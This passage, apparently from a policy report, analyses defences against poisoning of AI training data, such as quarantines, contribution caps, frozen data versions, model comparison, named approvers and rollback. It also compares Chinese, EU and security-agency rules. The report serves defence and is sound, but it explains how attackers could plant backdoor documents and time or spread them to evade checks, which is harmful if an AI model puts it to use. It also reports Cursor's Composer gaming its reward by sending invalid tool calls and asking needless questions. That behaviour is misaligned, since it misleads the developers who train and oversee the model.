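Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, software converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. Cursor releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. The post mentions no limit per user, waiting period or named approver, although Cursor may have controls it doesn't describe.

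Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, then changed the reward.

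Shopify, which provides software for online shops, retrains an agent that answers merchants' questions about their own stores. Each day, an automated judge finds conversations that went badly, and a panel of other models suggests corrections. The system replays each conversation with the correction, and the judge scores it again. Conversations that pass become training data. Those that still fail go to human annotators, so a bad answer that the judge passes could enter the training set without anyone reading it.

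OpenAI took about three days from the start of a release to recognise a fault that affected ordinary conversations. In that time, a product on a five-hour retraining cycle could release 14 versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

### Quarantine

A quarantine is a waiting period between collection and ingestion. It helps if somebody is likely to notice a problem during the wait and the developer checks again at the end.

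Frontrunning, the well-timed Wikipedia edit described earlier, works when developers don't check the saved copy of an article again before retraining. A developer can wait a day after saving the article, then compare the copy with the article's edit history and drop any text that volunteers have since removed. The comparison is necessary because the saved copy doesn't change during the wait. A day would be long enough for volunteers to catch most vandalism.

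Randomising the snapshot times makes the attack harder to time. Suppose a snapshot takes 24 hours and copies the articles in random order. A bad edit that stays up for ten minutes then has about a 0.7% chance (10 in 1,440) of being copied. To get 250 such edits into the snapshot, an attacker would have to make about 36,000 in a day, which volunteers would surely notice. The later check would then remove most of the 250 that got through. Neither measure stops a plausible edit that volunteers leave alone.

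The same approach suits comments on other websites, because moderators may delete spam days after it appears. Votes on a chatbot's answers are harder to check because no outsider can see them. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns, such as 100 votes on one obscure subject from accounts opened in the same week. By waiting longer, it can see more of the campaign before any of the votes affect the model.

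Quarantining new data makes the model less current. If a developer retrains every T days and holds new data for d days, the newest data in the model is between d and d + T days old, ignoring training time. With weekly retraining, a one-week quarantine makes that 7 to 14 days, instead of 0 to 7 without one. The extra week hardly matters for a chatbot whose developer releases a new version every few months, which Jain says is typical. For a spam filter, it could let an entire spam campaign through. The filter's operator could immediately block known spam addresses by hand and quarantine only the data that changes the model.

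Holding data back is also a problem for products like Composer, because their training method works best on data from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. If Cursor held each interaction for a week while still releasing a version every five hours, it would be training on reactions to a model more than 30 versions old. A quarantine long enough to be useful would probably force Cursor to release new versions less often.

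### Contribution caps

A contribution cap limits how much one source can add to the training set. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or network addresses account for a large share of the training data.

Suppose a developer accepts at most five documents per source in each retraining cycle, and an attacker needs 250 in the training data. The attacker would need 50 sources to add them all in one cycle. But if the developer keeps old data and adds to it each time, a single source can add all 250 over 50 cycles without exceeding the cap. Shopify's daily training run uses accumulated data because training on old and new examples together helps the model keep what it learned.

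The table shows how the same cap gets weaker as retraining gets faster.

| Time between cycles | Time for one source to add 250 documents | Sources needed to add 250 within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | About 4 days | 1 |
| 5 hours | About 10 days | 2 |
| 1 day | 50 days | 8 |
| 1 week | 50 weeks | 50 |

A developer therefore needs a lifetime cap as well. If each source can contribute at most 20 documents in total, the attacker needs at least 13 sources, however long the attack lasts. This limit would also exclude most of a good newspaper's articles, so the developer could raise it for a source after people have read a sample of its work.

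Discarding old data can have a similar effect. In an example from the data-storage company Snowflake, each new model trains on ten weeks of loan applications. With a cap of five documents a week, one source could have at most 50 in the training set at any time, so the attacker would need five sources. This works only if the developer trains each model from scratch, because discarded documents may still influence a model that continues training from the previous model's weights. It's unclear how much influence would remain, because Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned documents in a single training run instead of spreading them over 50 updates.

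Bursztein also suggests giving each further contribution from the same user less weight. For example, the first document might have a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, so 250 documents from one source would have a total weight of about 6.1. No experiment has shown whether a backdoor's success depends on total weight, so a fixed cap is easier to rely on.

What counts as a source matters as much as the size of the cap. A cap per website would barely affect the comment attack that Graf and colleagues studied, since the attacker could leave one comment on each of 250 sites. A cap per account works better where sites require accounts, although an attacker can evade it with false identities. For comments without accounts, the developer could treat all such comments on the web as one source and keep only a random 1% of them. By the earlier estimate, the attacker would then have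 to post about 630,000 comments instead of 6,300. The developer would also lose 99% of the honest comments, which may be acceptable for text of that kind.

With a cap of five votes per account, an attacker would need only 20 accounts to cast 100 votes, the number that had a clear effect in Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create an active black market in accounts, so a cap works better alongside checks for accounts that behave alike.

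### Freezing the data and comparing models

After the quarantine ends and the caps have been applied, the developer should freeze the remaining data as a numbered version and record its hash. Reviewers then check exactly the data that the model will learn from. Documents that arrive later must wait for the next cycle. Otherwise, an attacker could add poisoned documents after the review, and nobody could repeat the training run to find out what went wrong.

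The developer then trains a candidate model and compares it with the current one. Bursztein suggests testing both on a "golden" dataset, a hand-picked collection of attacks and normal content that the candidate must handle correctly before release. He also suggests a dark launch, in which the candidate processes live traffic but users don't see its answers. If the two versions of a spam filter disagree on 300 of 100,000 emails, staff can read those 300 in far less time than it would take to read the training data. Those emails could reveal an attack that had made the candidate accept a spammer's messages.

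The attacker must not be able to influence the test data. Snowflake's example compares the old and new models on the most recent four weeks of applications, and software promotes the new one if it does significantly better. This is a sensible way to check whether retraining has kept up with changes in the data, but an attacker who can influence recent training data may be able to influence recent test data too, and the poisoned model could then be promoted. A fixed, hand-checked test set avoids this problem, though it becomes outdated unless someone adds to it.

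Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss gradual damage. If the developer accepts any drop of less than one percentage point, and an attack lowers the score by half a point each cycle, the model loses 10 points in 20 cycles without failing a comparison. The developer should therefore also compare every candidate with an older, trusted model.

Developers need to check that their tests can detect the problems they are meant to catch. Shopify deliberately makes one of its agent's behaviours worse, then confirms that the matching score falls. A developer worried about slanted answers could train a separate copy of its model to prefer an invented brand and see whether the usual tests detect the preference. If they don't, a good result on those tests is only weak evidence that a model is free of that kind of attack.

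### What an approver needs to see

A named person should decide whether to release the candidate model, and the release should not go ahead if that person is away. Naming someone makes it clear who has to read the evidence and can say no. Someone whose bonus depends on releasing the model on time is a poor choice.

Average test scores are not enough for this decision. The approver needs:

- the data version, with the amount of new material from each kind of source and the largest changes since the last cycle;
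- the sources that reached their caps, and the material removed during quarantine;
- what human reviewers found, along with their measured recognition rate;
- test results compared with the previous model and the older trusted one, and a list of important risks that nobody tested;
- a sample of answers that changed;
- any objections from testers, in their own words;
- the version to restore if something goes wrong, and how long that would take.

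The GPT-4o case shows why objections belong on the list. OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The company later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. An approver can apply such a rule more easily if the developer agrees on it before setting a release date.

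Approvers can start approving candidates out of habit. A five-hour retraining cycle produces about 1,750 candidates a year, which would take one approver a full working year to review at an hour each. If one candidate in 500 were bad, the approver would see only three or four bad ones a year and might stop checking carefully. The developer can measure this by occasionally submitting a candidate with a known fault, just as it gives reviewers test documents. It can also require approval for fewer candidates, but it must then limit what can change without approval.

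### Small releases and rollback

After approval, the developer can release the model to a small share of users first. One per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would still have been five million people, but a fault affecting them would be much less serious than one affecting all 500 million.

A small release can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-32B for Automated Workflow Generation from Natural Language* (2026) reports a 35% gap in activation rates when Shopify first released a different model, which writes automated workflows for merchants, and says weekly retraining later closed the gap.

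A developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. For a product with as much traffic as Tab, 1% of users would generate that many requests in minutes. But the developer may not recognise the fault right away, since a slant or a change in tone may take days to become obvious. The trial should therefore have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of conversations, though even a long trial will probably not reveal a backdoor. The developer should also keep feedback from the trial out of the next training run until the trial ends.

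If a fault appears, the developer needs to restore an earlier model quickly. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Changing the model's standing instructions was faster and reduced some of the harm in the meantime. Bursztein advises companies to prepare for such emergencies by having a way to pause processing and knowing whom to call.

If poisoned data caused the fault, restoring the old weights solves only part of the problem, because the next retraining run would use the same data and could bring the fault back. The developer also has to stop retraining, use the provenance record to find the poisoned documents, and create a new data version without them. The developer may need to go back more than one model version. If one source added 250 documents over 50 retraining cycles, the previous model was trained on nearly all of them.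 Keeping a model from each month, as well as the latest few, would give the developer older versions to restore.

### Agreeing in advance what may change

US medical-device regulation gives an example of limits that a company sets before retraining. A manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to its device, which could mean a new application each time it improves an AI model. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

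The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The table applies them to two invented products: a program that marks possible wrist fractures on adults' X-rays and a spam filter that retrains daily.

| Part of the plan | Fracture program | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain on new X-rays from listed types of machine | Retrain on user reports, with a cap per account |
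| Procedure for making and testing them | Find at least as many fractures as before on separate test images, with no more false alarms | Pass the hand-checked test set and disagree with the old filter on less than 0.5% of mail |
| Assessment of their effects | Consider the risk of missed fractures, and how the changes affect one another | Consider the risk of blocking honest senders, and how the changes affect one another |

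If the retrained fracture program misses more fractures than the old one, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to read children's X-rays, the FDA has to review that change separately. The third part also covers the combined effect of all the planned changes. A similar assessment would have been useful for GPT-4o, since OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them.

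The FDA designed these plans to keep devices safe and effective as they improve, not specifically to defend against poisoning, so a backdoored model could stay within every limit they set. It's also much easier to list acceptable changes for a fracture program than for a general-purpose chatbot.

For a narrow product, though, the approach could leave people with fewer decisions to make. The spam filter's operator could let software release candidates that stay within the limits and send the rest to a named person. If 2% of daily candidates exceeded a limit, that person would have about seven to examine a year and could take a day over each. They should also examine a random few of the candidates that passed, because an attacker who knows the limits will try to stay within them.

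## What do rules require, and what do developers show that they do?

China's standards set numerical limits on what may enter a model's training data. EU law requires certain developers to guard against data poisoning, and security agencies in four countries have published non-binding technical advice. A developer could follow all of these and still train on a few hundred poisoned documents.

### China's test for each source

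China's main standard for generative AI services is GB/T 45654, published in English translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. A developer who follows it checks training data at four points:

1. Before collecting from a source, take a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", don't collect from that source.
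2. After collecting, sample what arrived from each source. If more than 5% is prohibited, don't train on that source's data.
3. Filter all the data with keywords, classifiers or human spot checks, and remove prohibited content.
4. Test the training data of each type, such as text or images. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be free of it.

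The 5% limit is in the main text of the standard and was already in the May 2024 draft, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces. The figures in the fourth step come from an appendix of reference methods, so a developer might be able to justify a different test.

The second check is useful because a website can change. If a site's owner keeps it clean for the first assessment and then fills it with banned material, the developer has another chance to reject it. But the standard defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset or something similar. A newspaper's articles and the comments below them can therefore count as one source, and a few bad comments will hardly affect the percentage.

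### What the limits let through

A sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to estimate how common prohibited content is. If the true share is 4%, the estimate will usually fall between 3.4% and 4.6%, however large the training set is. The sample is much less useful for finding rare content. As calculated earlier, it has about a 0.1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

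Finding one might not change the result either. Up to 160 of the 4,000 items can contain prohibited content before the training set fails. In a set of a billion documents, the same percentage allows 40 million.

The software check covers far more documents. A tenth of a billion is 100 million, which would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But the set passes with up to two million failures in that sample, so 25 more would not change the result. The check would help only if the developer investigated individual flags, as it would if a human reviewer found something suspicious.

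The limit for each source has the same weakness. If 250 of the 10,000 documents in a supplier's file are poisoned, that is 2.5%, so the file would stay under the 5% limit even if reviewers recognised every poisoned document and counted it as prohibited. The developer would then depend on the filter to remove them.

### Prohibited content and poison

Poisoned documents often contain nothing that the standard prohibits. The standard's checks on sources cover 29 categories, including incitement to subvert the state, damage to the national image, discrimination, pornography and copyright infringement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the draft of a related Chinese standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) and points out that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

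The table compares four kinds of planted material from earlier experiments with the categories.

| Planted material | Would it count as prohibited content? |
|---|---|
| Documents that make a model write gibberish after a trigger | Probably not |
| False articles about vaccines | Probably, as false and harmful information |
| Comments praising one company over a rival | Possibly, as a breach of business ethics, if the reviewer knew that someone had planted them |
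| Lists of numbers that pass on another model's preferences | Probably not |

The standard could therefore help against a health hoax, but it gives reviewers no reason to stop most backdoor documents. A hobby forum containing a few hundred such documents could pass. The standard could also exclude an honest source. If 6% of a news site's articles criticised the government in ways the standard prohibits, the developer would have to reject the whole site.

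Because of these priorities, a high pass rate under the Chinese standard is weak evidence that a training set is free of poison.

### Source records in the data standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) is a companion standard that took effect on the same day. It deals only with training data and is more specific about where material came from. The table lists the main entries it requires.

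| Where the material came from | What the developer must record |
|---|---|
| A website | The web address |
| An outside organisation or person | The dataset's name and the supplier, with a contract, licence or other authorisation |
| Users of the developer's service | The service's name, an identifier for the user and the user's authorisation |
| Another generative AI service, for fine-tuning data | The provider, version, time of collection and a data identifier |

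When a developer adds this information to individual samples, the entry for a web document must include the address of the document or its page. Assessors examine at least 1,000 samples from each type of source to check for these entries. The Standardization Administration of China's service standard has a similar test for data that developers collect themselves, and it gives timestamps as one example of what a collection record should contain.

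These records would help a developer start tracing an attack. An identifier for each user would let the developer find everything one person contributed, and could support reputation scores or contribution caps. For a web page, however, the record needs only an address, so it need not show who wrote a comment. Neither standard requires a hash of the document, so an investigator may be unable to show whether the text changed after collection.

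The data standard also requires developers to separate training data by batch and label the batches so that they can trace the content. For fine-tuning data that goes through several versions, they must record and publish what they changed and when. The assessment method includes a check of the record but no explicit check that developers published it.

One rule requires data of the same type, such as text in one language, to come from several sources that each supply at least 1% of it. This is hard to apply to the web. At most 100 sources can each supply 1%, so a crawl of a million websites could not satisfy the rule if every website counted as a source. The rule makes sense only if the developer treats the crawl as one source and a few licensed collections as others.

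The rule also sets a minimum, whereas a contribution cap would set a maximum. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 1% is a billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the amount of poisoned text that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, where the backdoor made models output gibberish. Having several sources reduces dependence on any one supplier, but it doesn't limit how much a dishonest supplier can add.

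### What the Chinese standards ask about poisoning

The data standard recommends that developers look for poisoned data and repair or filter it, whether the attacker wants to make the model worse in general or cause wrong answers on particular inputs.

This is only a recommendation, and the corresponding item in the assessment is optional, so a developer can comply without looking for poisoned documents. The assessment does require developers to separate batches and meet the limits on prohibited content.

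The service standard puts a stronger duty on developers after training. They must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model or using machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of selected training data. The 2024 draft that AGORA reproduces did not include this duty.

The standard doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Assessors look for a technical plan and records of inspections. A developer could run a weak test every month, find nothing and still meet the requirement. If an inspection does find a backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning may not remove it, as the earlier experiments showed.

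Developers must also repeat their own safety assessment after important updates. This supports checking a retrained model before release, but the standard does not define "important". A company that retrains every five hours might consider each update too small to need an assessment, even if dozens of them together change the model a great deal.

The rules require stricter human review for labeled training examples than for crawled web text. Different people must label and review the examples, and at least one reviewer must approve every example used to make the model safer. This would make it harder for one dishonest contractor to add bad safety examples. Other labeled examples need only a spot check in each batch. The 2024 draft also required developers to give annotators enough time for each task. Unfortunately, the final list of duties omits this requirement, and review is less useful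 when the labeler and reviewer both have to hurry.

### Recommended standards and binding rules in China

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so these standards do not bind developers as a law does. But the Standardization Administration of China says the service standard supports the official filing and registration of AI services, so a developer that ignored it might find that process harder. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given intense competition and the fast release of new models in China.

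China also has binding rules for chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, clean and label it to help prevent tampering, assess the safety of synthetic data and routinely inspect the training data. Work assistants and customer-service chatbots are exempt.

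Before launch, providers must send the authorities a safety assessment that covers how they process training data. They must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Serious violations can lead to a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation endangers people's life and health and causes harm. These fines would be trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service, which would be a much stronger reason to comply.

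The duty to inspect the data routinely could help when a companion chatbot learns from its users. But Latham & Watkins' summary gives no sample size or detection rate, so it's hard to judge how much protection the duty provides.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning. Many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices are high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot does not automatically count as high-risk.

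Article 10 adds data governance duties for the same systems. Developers must address how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they later processed it, such as by labeling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible. These duties support keeping provenance records, but the Act doesn't prescribe a hash, a sample size or a limit on each source. Developers therefore have more freedom than under the Chinese standards to choose a control that suits the attack, but assessors have fewer figures to check it against.

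A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model may have trouble meeting these duties. It can document its own fine-tuning data, but it probably can't trace the web pages used to train the original model unless that model's developer supplies the records.

The Act also covers systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as could happen when users' reactions to a biased model become training data for the next one. Developers can specify some changes in the original assessment and make them later without a completely new assessment, similar to the FDA's change control plans.

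The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's template for this summary covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Large developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content collected.

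Outsiders could use this list to check whether a known propaganda site was a large source, but it is less useful for finding a small one. If a developer crawled a million domains, the list would contain 100,000, and an attacker's 250 documents might be on any of the other 900,000. The summary therefore can't replace the developer's record for each document.

### Advice from security agencies

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners gives more technical detail on protecting data than any of these rules, but it is purely advisory. Agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand helped write it. In its announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages organisations to adopt the guidance.

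As described earlier, the agencies recommend hashes, signatures and an append-only log. They say that before ingestion, the developer should check the dataset as thoroughly as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign it. Software should verify the database's certificate before every training run. If this check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the database for changes.

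Stopping the run is a sensible rule because the check takes little compute compared with training a large model, although it can't detect documents that were poisoned before they were signed.

The agencies are more cautious about data crawled from the web. They call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" in the NSA's guidance, and recommend looking for agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appeared on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites.

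This could work well for common pictures, but much of the useful text on the web appears only once. A rule requiring many copies would remove original reporting and forum answers along with the poisoned text. It would also favour organised campaigns, such as the Pravda network, that repeat claims across many sites. To apply the rule to text, a developer would have to establish that the sites were independent, which Dong and colleagues found difficult when they tried to score websites by accuracy.

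The agencies recommend that organisations that can't properly check crawled data not use it until better ways to establish trust exist. This is realistic for a hospital training a small classifier on its own records, but it would be a drastic change for most developers of large language models.

CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* says that screening all incoming data is practical for smaller systems but isn't really possible at the scale large language models need. That is right if screening means people reading everything, but software can examine every document, as ordinary quality filters already do and as the Chinese standards require. It is harder to recognise a poisoned document that looks legitimate, and the agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

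The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have found that doubling the amount of clean text made little difference to a backdoor. Extra clean data may still help against attempts to degrade a model's general performance.

The agencies also advise operators to treat slow changes in a model as likely drift and sudden ones as possible attacks. This could mislead an operator whose model learns continuously, because an attacker can spread poisoned data over many retraining cycles so that the model changes slowly. Sudden changes are still worth investigating.

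The guidance recommends that organisations ask dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Because of the word "known", a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could sign honestly. A more useful certificate would describe what the supplier tested and how much planted poisoned data those tests found. The agencies similarly suggest that developers provide evidence about their filtering, such as test results.

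### NIST, OWASP and legal force

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks groups poisoning of generative models under supply-chain attacks. This grouping is useful because the poison may arrive in a dataset or in a model that someone else has already trained. The taxonomy describes possible defences, but it is a voluntary reference and does not require any of them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its recommendations include tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers and keeping versions of datasets. These recommendations overlap with the other guidance and give developers a convenient checklist, but they are voluntary.

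| Text | Legal force | What it asks about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| China's service standard, GB/T 45654 | Recommended, but supports official filing | Inspect the model for backdoors |
| China's data standard, GB/T 45652 | Recommended | Looking for poisoned data is optional |
| China's rules for companion chatbots | Binding | Help prevent tampering and inspect data routinely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the postponed duties apply | Take appropriate measures against poisoning |
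| EU AI Act, public training summary | Binding | No specific test for poisoning |
| Joint guidance from the NSA and its partners | Advice | Check and sign data, track its origin and filter it |
| NIST's taxonomy | Advice | Describes attacks and defences |
| OWASP's entry on poisoning | Advice | Track origins, vet suppliers and keep dataset versions |

Two companies can make a recommended standard binding between them by putting it in a contract. For example, a developer buying a fine-tuning file could require the supplier to keep the records described in the Chinese data standard and digitally sign the file, as the NSA recommends. This might be the quickest way to improve the records for licensed data, but it wouldn't work for anonymous web comments because the developer has no supplier to contract with.

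### What large developers disclose

Large developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. These cards can include little detail about the training data. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 lists the sources as public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It also describes filtering to maintain quality and to reduce personal information and harmful content, including sexual content involving minors.

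Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists similar sources, along with data the company generated itself. The cleaning methods it lists include deduplication and classification. Neither card's description of the training data specifies how much came from each website, whether the developer capped any source, or how often its filters caught data planted to poison the model.

These omissions don't show that the companies lack such controls. Anthropic researchers helped carry out the study by Souly and colleagues, so the company knows that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. It may have acted on that knowledge without publishing the details, or it may lack a reliable defence. An outsider can't tell which from the card's description of the data.

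Developers have reasons to keep some details private. An attacker who knew the exact limit for a new account could stay just below it. A full list of sources might also help a competitor or support a copyright lawsuit. But these reasons are weaker for test results. A developer could report that reviewers caught 30% of planted documents without revealing what the documents contained or how the filters worked.

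Companies sometimes reveal more after a failure. After its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained which tests it had run, what some testers had noticed and why managers released the model anyway. Those details make its approval process much easier to judge than a general statement about testing would. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card reported that early versions of the model sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in the company's own published research, because transcripts from that research had entered the training data.

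The incident shows that ordinary filtering can miss documents that change a model's behaviour, although nobody had planted those transcripts as an attack. It also shows that testers can notice some unexpected effects before release, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a backdoor, which they might never activate.

### What an open project makes possible

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit research institute Ai2, allows much closer inspection. Ai2 published the training data, the software that prepared it and versions of the models from different stages of training. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool can find passages in the training data that match a model's output.

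Outsiders can use this material to answer questions that a system card leaves open. They can count how many documents came from one domain, search comments for a claim, or run a test document through the filters. Graf and colleagues ran such a test on the filtering steps behind Dolma 3, the corpus used for Olmo 3, and found that planted comments could get through.

That result doesn't show that Olmo 3 is easier to poison than a closed model. The same comments might pass another developer's filters, but outsiders can't test this without access to those filters. Openness also lets attackers study the filters. Whether that risk outweighs the benefit of outside testing probably depends on how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses that researchers find.

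Published data isn't necessarily a complete provenance record, since it may not show who wrote each comment. Ai2 published its filtering software, but that doesn't show that a person approved each dataset. Provenance tracking, filtering and human approval are separate controls, and an outsider needs separate evidence for each.

The table shows what different kinds of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | What an outsider can conclude |
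|---|---|
| The developer says nothing about source limits | The limits are undisclosed; they may or may not exist |
| The developer says it filters harmful content | It reports using a filter, but not how well the filter finds poison |
| The developer publishes its code and data | Others can check the published process and repeat parts of it |
| The developer publishes results on planted test documents | Others can see how often its checks caught those particular attacks |
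| An independent auditor inspects the records of a training run | The auditor can check whether the developer used the controls in that run |

An independent audit could be particularly useful for closed developers because they would not have to publish their training documents. The auditor could randomly choose a few hundred documents from the final training set and ask the developer for each one's origin, hash and later changes. If the developer could provide these for 190 of 200 documents, the measured coverage would be 95%, which would be much more informative than a promise to track provenance. The auditor would still need to plant test documents to find out whether anyone checks the records for signs of an attack.

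## How would the four controls work together in a weekly retraining pipeline?

In this invented example, a company sells network equipment and runs a support model that answers customers' questions. Each week it retrains the model on 20,000 new documents. Of these, 17,000 come from 40 known sources, such as product forums and suppliers' manuals, and 3,000 come from 100 new domains that supply 30 each.

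Reading everything at two minutes a document would take 667 hours a week. The company's reviewers instead read six documents from each new domain and 400 chosen at random from the known sources. That takes 33 hours, or most of one person's working week. If they flag 5% of honest documents, they will have about 50 false alarms a week to investigate.

The company has some other rules:

- The record for each document gives its address, account, fetch time and hash, along with the domain's registration date and hosting company. The record for each model lists the data it was trained on.
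- New domains start with a reputation score of 0.50. The known sources all score above 0.90.
- The company admits 10 of the 30 documents from each new domain, chosen at random. A known source can add up to 500 documents a week. A single account can add 20 in total before someone has to read them all.
- Documents wait seven days. Software then fetches each page again and drops any text the site has removed.
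- A named manager approves each new model after comparing it with last week's model and one from six months ago.

### An attack from ten new domains

If an attacker registers ten domains and poisons 3 of the 30 documents on each, reviewers have a 50% chance of reading a poisoned document from any given domain and a 99.9% chance of reading at least one across all ten. If they recognise half of the poisoned documents they read, their chance of finding one is 27% for a given domain and 96% across all ten.

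Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the poisoned examples in a subtle attack. *SAGE* (2026) reports that professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples whose labels had been left intact. If the company's reviewers missed the same share, their chances would be about 8% and 57%.

The 96% figure is only the chance of finding at least one of the ten domains. At half recognition, reviewers would flag fewer than three of them on average. If the company removed only those, about 22 of the 30 poisoned documents would remain. The cap would reduce these to about seven, but it would also discard up to 2,000 documents a week, most of them legitimate. The company has to choose the ten documents from each domain at random, or the attacker could put the poison in the documents it would choose first.

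Investigators could use the provenance record to find and remove the remaining documents. Once reviewers flag one domain, an investigator can look for others with the same registration date or hosting company. If those details connect all ten domains, a single flag is enough to remove all 30 documents. A careful attacker could avoid this by registering the domains at different times and using different hosts.

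### A known source in new hands

Another attacker has taken over a known source and poisons 30 of its 425 documents in one week. The 400 random readings give reviewers a 51% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. If reviewers recognize only half of the poisoned documents they read, their chance of catching one is 30%. The other checks raise no alarm because the source still has a high reputation score, the hashes match, and 425 documents is below the cap.

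Quarantine gives the rightful owner time to notice the takeover. Software developers have a similar problem when an attacker takes over a package, a piece of shared code that many programs download automatically. The article *package managers need to cool down* (2026) proposes waiting before installing new versions. It cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) recommends a seven-day delay and notes that three major compromises occurred within two weeks in March 2026.

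insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting works and points out that it delays security fixes. Waiting could also delay an urgent correction to a supplier's manual from reaching the support model, so staff would need a way to add such corrections by hand.

Quarantine probably works less well for documents than for software. Security companies can examine what a malicious program does, but a poisoned document does nothing until a model trains on it. The company retraining the model therefore depends mainly on the site's owner or readers to report the poisoned document.

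The record can help if it shows a change, such as a new registered owner or a sudden burst of posts from a dormant account. Reviewers could then read 50 of the source's documents, which would take 100 minutes. They would have a 98% chance of reading at least one poisoned document, and about an 84% chance of identifying at least one if they had a 50% chance of recognizing each one they read.

### Two documents a week from a trusted account

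The most patient attacker uses a trusted account on a known forum to add two poisoned documents a week for a year, 104 in total. If reviewers recognize half of the poisoned documents they see, random review has only a 2.3% chance of finding one in any given week. The chance of finding at least one rises to 71% over the year, but it doesn't pass 50% until about week 30, when the account has added nearly 60 documents.

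Quarantine only delays this attack by a week, because the account's owner is the attacker and nobody else has a reason to complain. The weekly cap has no effect. After ten weeks, the lifetime cap blocks the account until a reviewer has read all 20 of its documents. Reading them together takes 40 minutes and may reveal a pattern that would be hard to notice in one document, such as the same bad advice in every post.

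It's unclear whether 104 documents would be enough to change the model. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not, but a support model might need more or fewer. For some attacks, the percentage of poisoned documents matters more than the count. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in 10,000. The patient attacker supplies only 0.01% of each week's documents, so an attack that depends on the percentage would probably fail.

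The table summarises what each control adds.

| Control | Ten new domains | Taken-over source | Trusted account over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | May link the ten domains | May show a change of owner or habits | Groups all the account's documents |
| Reputation score | Sends the domains to closer review | No help until someone finds the attack | No help until someone finds the attack |
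| Contribution cap | Cuts the poison by about two-thirds | No effect | Stops the account at 20 documents until someone reads them |
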